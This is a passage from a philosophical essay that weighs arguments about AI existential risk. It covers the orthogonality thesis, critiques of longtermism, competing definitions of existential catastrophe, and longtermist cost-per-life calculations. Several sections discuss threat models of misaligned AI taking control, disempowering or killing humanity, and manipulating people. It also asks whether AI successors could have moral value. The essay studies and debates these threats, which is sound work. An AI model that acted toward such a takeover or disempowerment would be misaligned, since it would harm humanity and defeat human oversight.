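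He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The maximizer would then rewrite its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its mind for this reason would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. He admits the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

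Häggström also says that Müller and Cannon are right only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He is sceptical but doesn't rule them out, so he concludes that the possibility that they are true lowers the risk without eliminating it. Even if all three are true, we would be safe only if the true morality forbids exterminating us.

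Häggström seems to me to have the stronger argument about logic, because the second premise is only that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together. People who reflect on their goals sometimes end up with worse ones. But he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have fixed goals, so Müller and Cannon's objection may still be a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk.

The prediction therefore does depend partly on moral philosophy, specifically on whether moral truths exist and motivate those who know them. Utilitarians disagree about this. A utilitarian who thought that any superintelligent mind would discover utilitarianism and act on it might expect a wonderful future, though humans might not be part of it. Müller and Cannon still think that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

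### Where the fear came from

The best-known historical criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In a 2024 paper, they ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements include people who want to enhance human beings, settle space or create minds superior to ours. Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

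The paper is mainly about why people want to build AGI, but Torres applies the same history to those who fear it. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to these movements. The philosopher Alice Crary objects that longtermism draws attention away from present injustice. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds apocalyptic fears about AI especially among people influenced by longtermist philosophers.

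In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of this history. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume AI will greatly shape the future, much as American Republicans and Democrats share assumptions about voting and free speech. But Brennan says Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, even though some effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists.

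According to Brennan, Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts. People who think AI might wipe us out in 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. This overstates the role of facts in disagreements about priorities, because two people could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about how much of the world's money should go to reducing it. Brennan's explanation fits the danger argument better, because there people mainly dispute the size of the risk.

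The fear is also older than the movements that now promote it. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Nuclear weapons had already made people fear that technology could end humanity. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* discusses Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people could now produce disasters too large for them to imagine. Anders cared about the people who would never be born, but he wasn't a longtermist in the modern sense.

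Even if longtermists had invented the danger argument, rejecting it for that reason would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from. If a man suspects that his kitchen is on fire because of his horoscope, the horoscope isn't evidence either way, and he still has to check the kitchen to find out.

### Whether the estimates are skewed

Nobody can directly check how dangerous AI is, so we rely partly on the judgement of people who have studied the risk. Their history could matter if it affected who they are. This worry is fairer than the genetic fallacy, because it gives a reason to distrust their estimates without claiming that the estimates must be wrong.

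Suppose that 100 people study the danger argument. Twenty of them put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the other eighty put it at 1%, so their average estimate is 4.8%. All twenty of the more worried people then make a career of studying the danger, but only eight of the others do. The average among these 28 specialists is 14.6%, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. A journalist who interviewed only the specialists would get an average about three times that of the original group.

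In this example people select themselves by their opinion of the risk. Selection by moral motive could push the average estimate either way. A longtermist might think a 0.1% risk worth a career, while someone who cares only about people alive today might require 5%. Longtermism could therefore keep people with low estimates in the field and bring the average down. But people whose jobs and friendships depend on AI risk might find it hard to conclude that the risk is small, and might be too lenient with arguments that it is large. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives to a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI and perhaps the priority of working on it.

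Researchers could test for this by asking people to estimate the risk before they hear the moral case for working on it, then recording who joins the field and who leaves. If people with low estimates left more often, or if estimates rose after a moral conversion with no new technical information, that would be evidence of skew. Researchers could also give the same technical material to longtermists and to equally knowledgeable people who reject longtermism, and compare their answers. They could compare the two groups' forecasts of nearer events too, such as whether an AI agent will evade a certain kind of control by a certain date. If longtermists' forecasts were consistently too high and other people's were not, we should trust longtermists' long-range estimates less.

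The evidence so far is much weaker than this. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if people achieve it, would kill or permanently disempower humanity in the next 100 years. That is close to Carlsmith's first estimate and half of Ord's, although the three questions differ. The survey suggests that the worry isn't confined to people with a particular moral motive. But the experts may have read the same books, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. Even clear proof of skew would justify lowering the estimates, but not to zero.

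### Counting deaths instead of lost potential

The complaint about definitions has the firmest basis, because the usual definition of existential catastrophe includes a value judgement. In the 2023 Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes a "colloquial" meaning of existential risk, that everyone might die, from a "canonical" one, that humanity might fail to fulfil its long-term potential. Torres says people who use the canonical meaning often imagine this potential as colonizing space and creating enormous numbers of digital people. Torres thinks everyone should care about existential risk in the colloquial sense and nobody should care about it in the canonical sense.

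To test how much depends on the definition, we can replace "humanity loses its potential" with "everyone alive dies" in Carlsmith's argument. The moral premise becomes much easier to accept, but the argument now also has to predict that AI systems that take power would kill everyone. They could leave people alive, much as people have left chimpanzees alive in reserves, so the new outcome is no more likely than the original one.

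The two definitions also pick out different events:

| Event | Does it destroy humanity's potential? | Does it kill everyone alive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes | Yes |
| AI keeps people alive but permanently powerless | Probably | No |
| AI kills everyone, and happy, conscious machines flourish | Perhaps not | Yes |
| AI persuades everyone to stop having children | Yes, if nothing worthwhile replaces us | No |
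| A nuclear war kills billions, and the survivors rebuild | No | No |

The example about children comes from *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025). In it, an AI convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process can be bad, because of the suffering it involves and the lives it cuts short. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations, or of things like art and science, makes extinction worse.

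Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but still regards a violent extinction as the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have as many victims. It might also bring a special kind of despair, because people could no longer console each other, as they often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. So a person can reject the canonical definition and still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, including a reason to value the 800,000 expected lives in the example programme.

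The choice of definition matters more when preventing one disaster risks another. Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to risk nuclear war to prevent AGI. Torres cites a study in which about 3 billion people survive a war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would kill about 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive today, and extinction would kill 1.6 times as many. Someone who counts only deaths should accept an added risk of war only if it is less than 1.6 times the resulting reduction in the risk of extinction. Someone who makes the same prediction about AI but counts lost potential could accept a risk of war hundreds of times larger, because the survivors might rebuild.

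*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate are discussing. This would make the debate clearer, but it would leave out futures in which people survive but have no power, which are central to Carlsmith's argument.

People disagree about "AI safety" for similar reasons. Researchers often use the term mainly for work on keeping powerful systems under control, and leave problems such as discrimination to "AI ethics". Gebru and Torres use "safety" more as an engineer would. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test one as undefined as AGI. By that standard, a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is unsafe even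 if it endangers only the patient. Their standard also gives people a reason to worry about AGI that doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

The definition that prevails may influence who gets funding and attention. This concern is behind the Distraction Argument. Swoboda and colleagues examine it along with the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and they consider these the three most popular objections. None of the three is that the danger argument is utilitarian.

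Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the Distraction Argument as the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from harms AI is causing now, because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. They add that more money could support work on both present and future harms. Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would count against giving AI risk priority, not against the prediction that AI is dangerous.

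### A critic who rejects longtermism and fears AGI

If the danger argument depended on longtermism, people who reject longtermism would have no reason to accept it. Torres, one of longtermism's harshest critics, is a good test. Torres found the danger argument somewhat convincing until shortly before the 2023 essay, but said in the essay that there was no plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone. Torres also rejected appeals to technology beyond our understanding, because on that basis anything might happen.

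Torres later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Truthdig in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The review is hostile, but Torres agrees with the book that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". It might do so as a side effect, the way people destroy ant colonies when they build roads. Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* that Torres has given a similar warning in the *Washington Post*.

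Torres had already rejected longtermism by 2023, so a change of mind about future generations can't explain the difference between the essay and the review. The change is easy to exaggerate, because Torres claims in the review only that a superintelligence would be deadly if someone built one, and doesn't think anyone is close to doing so. In the 2025 journal article, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the doomers' position. These views are consistent, since superintelligence could be both deadly and a long way off. Torres is only one critic, and we can't tell from this how many others agree, but the example shows that a person can accept the central prediction without the longtermist premise.

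Torres's moral views do affect which policy Torres supports. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence, but their organization said in a 2024 report that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems. Torres wants a permanent ban, partly on the grounds that no one could keep such a system under control for long. The other reason is that Torres values the human species for its own sake and expects that even a controlled superintelligence would lead to humans being replaced.

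## How counting future lives makes AI risk the top priority

The example programme saves an average of 800,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. Longtermists can put the cost of the same programme at about one cent per life, because they also count everyone who would live later if humanity survived. Most of the arithmetic behind that figure comes from two papers by Bostrom.

### From lost seconds to extinction

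Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost by waiting to settle space. It supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that about 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average one, for a total of 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every second of delay means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

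Bostrom thinks utilitarians should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of settling space sooner. Settling space even one second earlier would create more people than any charity could hope to save, but people can realistically cause delays of only years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the future is a billion years long and equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value. Extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay.

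Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He says that for standard utilitarians, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By this reasoning, a total utilitarian should accept a very long delay in AI development for a small gain in safety. People who expect to die during the delay might not accept it, a problem Bostrom took up in 2026.

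The argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about a century:

10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years ÷ 100 years per life = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. The value of reducing the risk of extinction is then:

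gain = reduction in probability × value of the future

For the example programme, that gives:

0.0001 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>12</sup> expected lives

$10<sup>10</sup> ÷ 10<sup>12</sup> = $0.01 per expected life

People alive today make up less than a millionth of this total. A total utilitarian who accepts the figures would fund the programme even if nobody alive today would benefit from it.

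### Comparing AI safety with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use this reasoning to make a comparison with money spent on people alive now. They argue that in the most important decisions we face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions include how a society spends its money and how a graduate chooses a career. The far future here means anything more than about a century away.

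If we can change the chance that the world enters a condition that lasts for an extremely long time, the effects of what we do now won't fade. Extinction is one such condition, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Permanent rule by an AI system might be another, as might a dictatorship whose police and army consist of AI systems. For many other decisions, Greaves and MacAskill accept the objection that the effects fade over time, or at least that we can't foresee them.

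They then estimate the expected number of future lives. Even a small chance of a huge population can dominate this estimate. Suppose our best guess is ten billion lives per century for a million years. A 50% chance that there will be no future people would only halve the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would multiply it by about a hundred.

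Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup> lives. They also try a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup>, which someone could reach by giving humanity a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. Their restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> assumes that people never leave Earth and that computers never become conscious. The choice between these makes a great difference to the programme's price, but all of them are far from the price for present people alone:

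| Lives at stake | Expected lives the programme saves | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today only) | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (restricted estimate) | 10<sup>10</sup> | $1 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Bostrom's figure for Earth) | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 cent |
| 10<sup>18</sup> (low estimate) | 10<sup>14</sup> | a hundredth of a cent |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (main estimate) | 10<sup>20</sup> | a ten-billionth of a dollar |

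For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence about what AI safety work achieves. Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, so they assume 0.1% to be cautious. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, the same rate stipulated for the example programme. Even on the restricted estimate, spending $100 on AI safety would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

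Other ways of preventing extinction add far fewer future lives per dollar in their calculations. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on strengthening healthcare against pandemics adds only 0.02 future lives, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 0.00003. Neither saves more lives than spending the same amount on bednets, unless the future holds more lives than the restricted estimate.

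AI's lead over pandemics, about 5,000 to 1, doesn't depend on the number of future lives. Extinction would prevent the same future lives whether AI or a virus caused it, so their number cancels out of the comparison. Counting future lives can put extinction risks as a group above malaria. But AI ranks first in that group only because of the estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, which is largely guesswork.

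The estimate also assumes that few people are already working on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill noted in 2021 that only one major foundation had made AI safety and policy a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. As more money goes into AI safety, the next billion dollars will probably achieve less.

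### Removing the premises one at a time

To get from the programme to a trillion lives at a cent each, we must add up wellbeing across possible people, give later lives full weight, be neutral about risk, and assume that humanity will be safe for a very long time once the danger from AI has passed. We can test how much each premise matters by removing it and comparing the new result with the result for bednets.

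If bednets could go on saving lives at $4,000 each, $10 billion would save 2.5 million people. The programme would do as much good if humanity's survival were worth 25 billion lives, because 1 in 10,000 of 25 billion is 2.5 million. Eight billion people are already alive, so future generations would only have to count for as much as 17 billion lives, rather than 10<sup>16</sup>.

If possible people don't count at all, the programme costs $12,500 per life saved, about three times as much as bednets. A forum post called *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than the best global health charities if it cost less than $234 billion. At the programme's rate, the same reduction would cost $1 trillion. A government might still find this worthwhile, but it would not be the cheapest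 way to save lives.

Giving possible people much less weight has a smaller effect than ignoring them. If we counted each future life as a hundred-thousandth of a present one, 10<sup>16</sup> of them would still be worth 100 billion present lives, and the programme would easily beat bednets. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for people who value diversity, which might increase ever more slowly as the population grows. He says the conclusion can still hold as long as some significant part of what we value grows in proportion to the population.

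Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI risk may matter even on many person-affecting views, because an AI takeover need not cause extinction. If a large population will exist either way, preventing a cruel and permanent regime makes future lives better instead of adding more of them. This seems right, although it depends partly on whether AI systems in that population would count morally. The argument doesn't support the example programme, which is assumed only to prevent deaths.

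Discounting later lives weakens the case more. If 100 million people are born each year and we give each year's births 1% less weight than the previous year's, a person born a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a person today. All future generations together count for only 10 billion lives, and the programme costs about $5,600 per life once we include people alive now. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year it costs about $3,600 per life, and it breaks even with bednets at roughly 0.6%.

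Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting wellbeing just because it comes later. Economists are more divided, with 38% of specialists in one survey agreeing that the discount rate on wellbeing should be zero. People often discount future money for other reasons, such as that their descendants will probably be richer, but that isn't a reason to care less about whether those descendants exist.

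Dropping neutrality about risk can strengthen or weaken the case for funding the programme. Extinction is among the worst things that could happen, so people who especially want to avoid terrible outcomes have more reason to fund it. But people who want to be confident that they personally made a difference should choose bednets, because the programme has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction, while bednets would almost certainly save a great many people.

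Greaves and MacAskill take more seriously the worry that expected value leads to "fanaticism". They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if we take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. We could avoid this result by ignoring very small probabilities, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that we would then sometimes have to refuse a slightly less likely prize no matter how much larger it was.

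Fanaticism isn't much of a problem for the programme as a whole. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. The programme's chance of success is a hundred times greater than the cyclist's risk. But someone who gives $10,000 towards the programme has only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of determining whether it succeeds. A theory that ignores tiny chances might therefore imply that a government should fund the programme and a private donor should buy bednets. It might also exclude the one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, but the restricted estimate leaves that chance out and still comes to $1 per life.

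### If the danger never passes

The remaining premise is that humanity will be safe once it gets past AI. Thorstad challenges it in *High risk, low reward* without disputing total utilitarianism or expected value. He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

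v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that we cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If we survive, we can expect 1/r centuries' worth of value, counting this one, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out because, when it is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises our chance of survival more but saves a shorter future. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

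Suppose that the total risk of extinction is 10% per century and that 10<sup>10</sup> people live in each century. The example programme's cut of 0.01 percentage points is a thousandth of that risk, so f is 0.001. The programme gains 10<sup>7</sup> expected lives, at $1,000 each. That is 100,000 times the price based on Bostrom's figure, which assumes that humanity lasts for a billion years. A species with a 10% chance of dying out every century can't expect to last that long.

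The same programme looks worse the more dangerous we think the world is:

| Constant risk per century | Expected lives the programme saves | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 million | $4,000 |
| 20% | 5 million | $2,000 |
| 10% | 10 million | $1,000 |
| 1% | 100 million | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | $10 |

This result is awkward for people who argue both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. But even if Thorstad's objection is right, the programme is still more cost-effective than bednets unless the risk is more than 40% per century. At 10%, it saves lives for a quarter of what bednets cost. The objection does remove the enormous margin that longtermists rely on when they say that the exact numbers don't matter.

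Thorstad considers several ways to restore the programme's cost advantage. One is to assume that each century is better than the last because the population grows. The price at 10% risk then falls from $1,000 to $100 if value rises in proportion to the number of centuries from now, and to about $5 if value rises with the square of that number. But growth like this can't continue forever on one planet, and high risk still reduces the gain.

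Lowering the risk in every future century would also help, but by less than one might expect. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting it to 18% in all centuries adds only five-ninths of the value of one century. It is also hard to imagine an institution founded today that would still be reducing risk in a million years.

### Whether the risk will fall

Longtermists can best answer Thorstad by denying that the risk is constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which it had the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If we get through this period, the risk might fall and stay low.

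If the risk is 10% in each of this century and the next, and 0.01% per century after that, the programme would gain about 9 billion expected lives at roughly $1 each. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries instead of two, each life would cost about $150, because we probably wouldn't survive until the safer period.

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving. If it lasts all year, the person is almost certain to die anyway and should focus on enjoying the time left.

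The cost per life would return to one cent only if the risk fell to about one in a million per century. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 to 100 million years, so one in a million is the low end of their natural rate. The one-cent cost therefore requires all human-made dangers, including weapons nobody has invented yet, to become almost negligible and stay that way for millions of years.

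Thorstad isn't convinced by the reasons people give for expecting the risk to fall sharply. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so if one of them began to care about everyone on Earth, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. That would help, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of many thousands.

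Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, while longtermists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Even if it would be rational for the world to spend more on safety, each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

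Thorstad leaves aside what may be the most relevant possibility, that AI itself will end the dangerous period. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with advanced AI might manage all the other risks. If so, surviving the arrival of AI could be worth far more than surviving a pandemic, and there would be a better reason to make AI risk the top priority than a guess about what $1 billion would buy. But this argument requires another prediction, that AI will be powerful enough to protect humanity from everything else and that people will use it that way.

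*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that because we don't know the long-run risk, the possibility that it is low has a large effect on the average. The reply cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a well-known estimate of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to risks of 10% and 1% per century, the programme costs about $180 per life, much closer to the $100 at the lower risk than to the $1,000 at the higher one.

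The reply also quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance that surviving this century would lead to a future with 10<sup>16</sup> lives is enough to bring the price down to $1. The price based on this possibility alone would return to $10,000 only if we were more than 99.9999% sure that there will be no such future.

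This answer to Thorstad largely succeeds, since 1% is not an unreasonable probability for something so uncertain. But it restores only part of the original margin, and someone who thinks a safe future has a one in a billion chance would face the problem of fanaticism again. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors in these calculations puts the value of reducing existential risk substantially below leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the moral case for it. The case for the example programme holds under his simple model because of the effect the programme is assumed to have, and the case for a less effective programme might not.

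### Where the moral premises enter

The formula multiplies a probability by a value, and the moral premises affect only the value. A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about the living can agree that the probability is 1 in 10,000, but the first will calculate that the programme costs one cent per life saved and the second that it costs $12,500. If we should choose the option with the greatest expected value, these costs determine how the programme ranks against others.

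Counting future lives also makes the ranking depend less on how strong the danger argument is. Suppose the programme lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million, a thousandth of the stipulated amount. If we count only people alive today, the price rises to $12.5 million per life, which few governments would pay. If we count 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it rises from one cent to $10, still far below the price of saving a life with bednets. On these figures, Thorstad's doubts about AI catastrophe would have to be very large to change a total utilitarian's mind.

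Whether the programme helps at all matters much more. If it accidentally raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, it would reduce the expected number of future lives by a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without realizing how much science would matter. They still think it too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. Whether they are right depends on how the work affects AI systems and the companies that build them, and total utilitarians have no special insight into that.

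## When utilitarian premises count against protecting humanity

The example programme saves future lives at a cent each only if nothing of value happens after AI kills everyone. That would be a safe assumption about a large enough asteroid. But AI systems that killed us would presumably still be running afterwards, and total utilitarianism counts wellbeing in any being that has it. If those systems had good lives, or created others that did, a total utilitarian would have to set their wellbeing against the loss:

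gain = reduction in probability × (value of the human future − value of the AI future)

Suppose again that the human future is worth 10<sup>16</sup> lives. What the programme achieves now depends on how good the AI future would be in comparison:

| Value of the AI future | Expected future lives gained | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 cent |
| Half as good as the human future | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 cents |
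| 99% as good | 10<sup>10</sup> | $1 |
| Equally good | None (only the 800,000 present lives remain) | $12,500 |
| 1% better | A loss equivalent to 10<sup>10</sup> | The programme does harm |

If the AI future were better by one part in a million, the programme would save 800,000 people alive today but give up the equivalent of a million future lives. A total utilitarian should then oppose the programme even if it cost nothing. The example doesn't rule out a better AI future, because it specifies that AI might kill everyone but not what the AI would do afterwards.

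A total utilitarian could also oppose the programme without believing in happy machines. Torres describes pessimists who think human life contains so much suffering that an empty world would be better. Most of them forbid killing anyone to bring that about, but a total utilitarian who agreed with them about the suffering would find it hard to justify that ban.

### Losing humanity and losing the future

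Longtermists' definition of "human" can hide the difference between the end of humanity and the end of everything valuable. Torres notes that Greaves and MacAskill, like Bostrom, use the word broadly, to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, an AI that killed all 8 billion of us might not have caused human extinction. Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction could therefore disagree about whether to build an AI species that could replace us.

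According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that attacks utilitarianism in AI companies, the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished an "x-risk", which threatened all intelligent life originating on Earth, from an "hx-risk", which threatened humans in particular. If blissful machines replaced us, that would be a large hx-risk but hardly an x-risk.

People could also lose control of the world without dying out. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It calls the subject very speculative, and says that whether such a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% should make little difference to what we do now. That view is reasonable if nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, but for someone who counts only people alive today,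 the difference is 5.2 billion deaths.

### The missing premise in the case for delay

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used this distinction against people who want to delay AI for the sake of safety. The writer thought their usual argument went roughly like this:

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. (This is Bostrom's astronomical waste argument.)
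2. Delaying AI would allow more time for safety research and regulation, which would make it less likely that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.
3. Therefore, we should delay AI, even if some people alive today miss medical advances that would have saved them.

The first premise is about losing value and the second is about losing humanity. The argument needs another premise to connect them, which is that AI systems that replaced us would create little value compared with what humanity would have created.

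The forum writer said that effective altruists rarely defend this premise. Many of them in fact hold that consciousness depends on what a mind computes rather than what it is made of, which suggests that advanced AI could be conscious. The writer suspected that the usual argument relies on a preference for the human species itself. To show how odd this preference is, the writer compared a takeover to the normal turnover of generations, in which everyone now alive also dies and is replaced by people who don't yet exist.

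The writer agreed that it would be a disaster for the people who died if AI killed everyone. But that loss to 8 billion living people has to be weighed against what the same people might gain from having AI sooner, and 10<sup>16</sup> future lives no longer decide the question. The writer also accepted that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, but denied that the usual case was one.

This argument is good as a criticism of the standard case's logic but weaker as an account of its proponents' motives. The writer assembled the "standard case" from conversations and posts, and admitted that it might not represent the views of most effective altruists. People often leave out a premise because they think it is obvious. Anyone who pictures the AI as a paperclip maximizer has already assumed that it would create little of value, and Bostrom's 2013 example of machines that take over but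 lack consciousness makes the assumption explicit. But the assumption needs more defence than an imagined example, because if it is false, the programme could be harmful rather than the best use of money.

### What our replacements would be worth

Some people in the forum discussion attempted that defence. One objected that the writer had shifted the burden of proof, because it is a strong claim that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and we don't know whether AI systems can have wellbeing. The writer answered that an AI civilization could turn out much better or much worse than ours, so the uncertainty was symmetrical and we should suspend judgement.

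A utilitarian deciding whether to fund the programme has to make a judgement despite the uncertainty. We know that humans are conscious, but we don't know whether AI systems would be. If there is a 90% chance that the AI future contains no wellbeing and a 10% chance that it is as good as ours, the programme's cost per life rises only from 1 cent to about 1.1 cents. Doubts about AI consciousness therefore restore the utilitarian case for the programme, unless conscious AI systems could live far better than we do. If their future would be 20 times as good as ours, even a 10% chance of it has twice the expected value of the human future, and the programme does expected harm.

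The forum writer's more interesting answer was that the danger argument assumes AI systems will have preferences. If they don't, they matter less morally, but there is also less reason to fear them. This answer works well for utilitarians who think wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, but not for those who think it consists of pleasant experiences, since a chess program can pursue checkmate without enjoying it. On the second view, an AI could be extremely dangerous and have no moral worth.

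Even conscious machines might not create much happiness. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion of the AI Frontiers essay, one commenter says that people who want to fill the universe with flourishing AI systems still have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned system will pursue whatever goals it has. Another replies that a misaligned system that aims to maximize its own wellbeing might do so very successfully.

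Wellbeing could also arise as a by-product. Farmers don't keep chickens for the chickens' benefit, and whether the chickens have good lives depends largely on which methods are cheapest. Similarly, an AI that cared only about making paperclips might build millions of conscious workers, who could be content or miserable. This makes it harder to assume that the AI future would have no value, but its value could be negative.

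Other people in the 2025 discussion said that AI systems wouldn't share our values, so the universe would be worse by our standards. The writer asked whose standards these were, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. The critics answered that each generation shares far more values with its children than it would with a machine. The writer replied that AI systems learn from human data too. Either way, the critics had moved away from total utilitarianism, in which only the amount of wellbeing matters, not whether we would approve of how it came about. One of them said that they valued a human civilization more than an AI civilization that had killed everyone.

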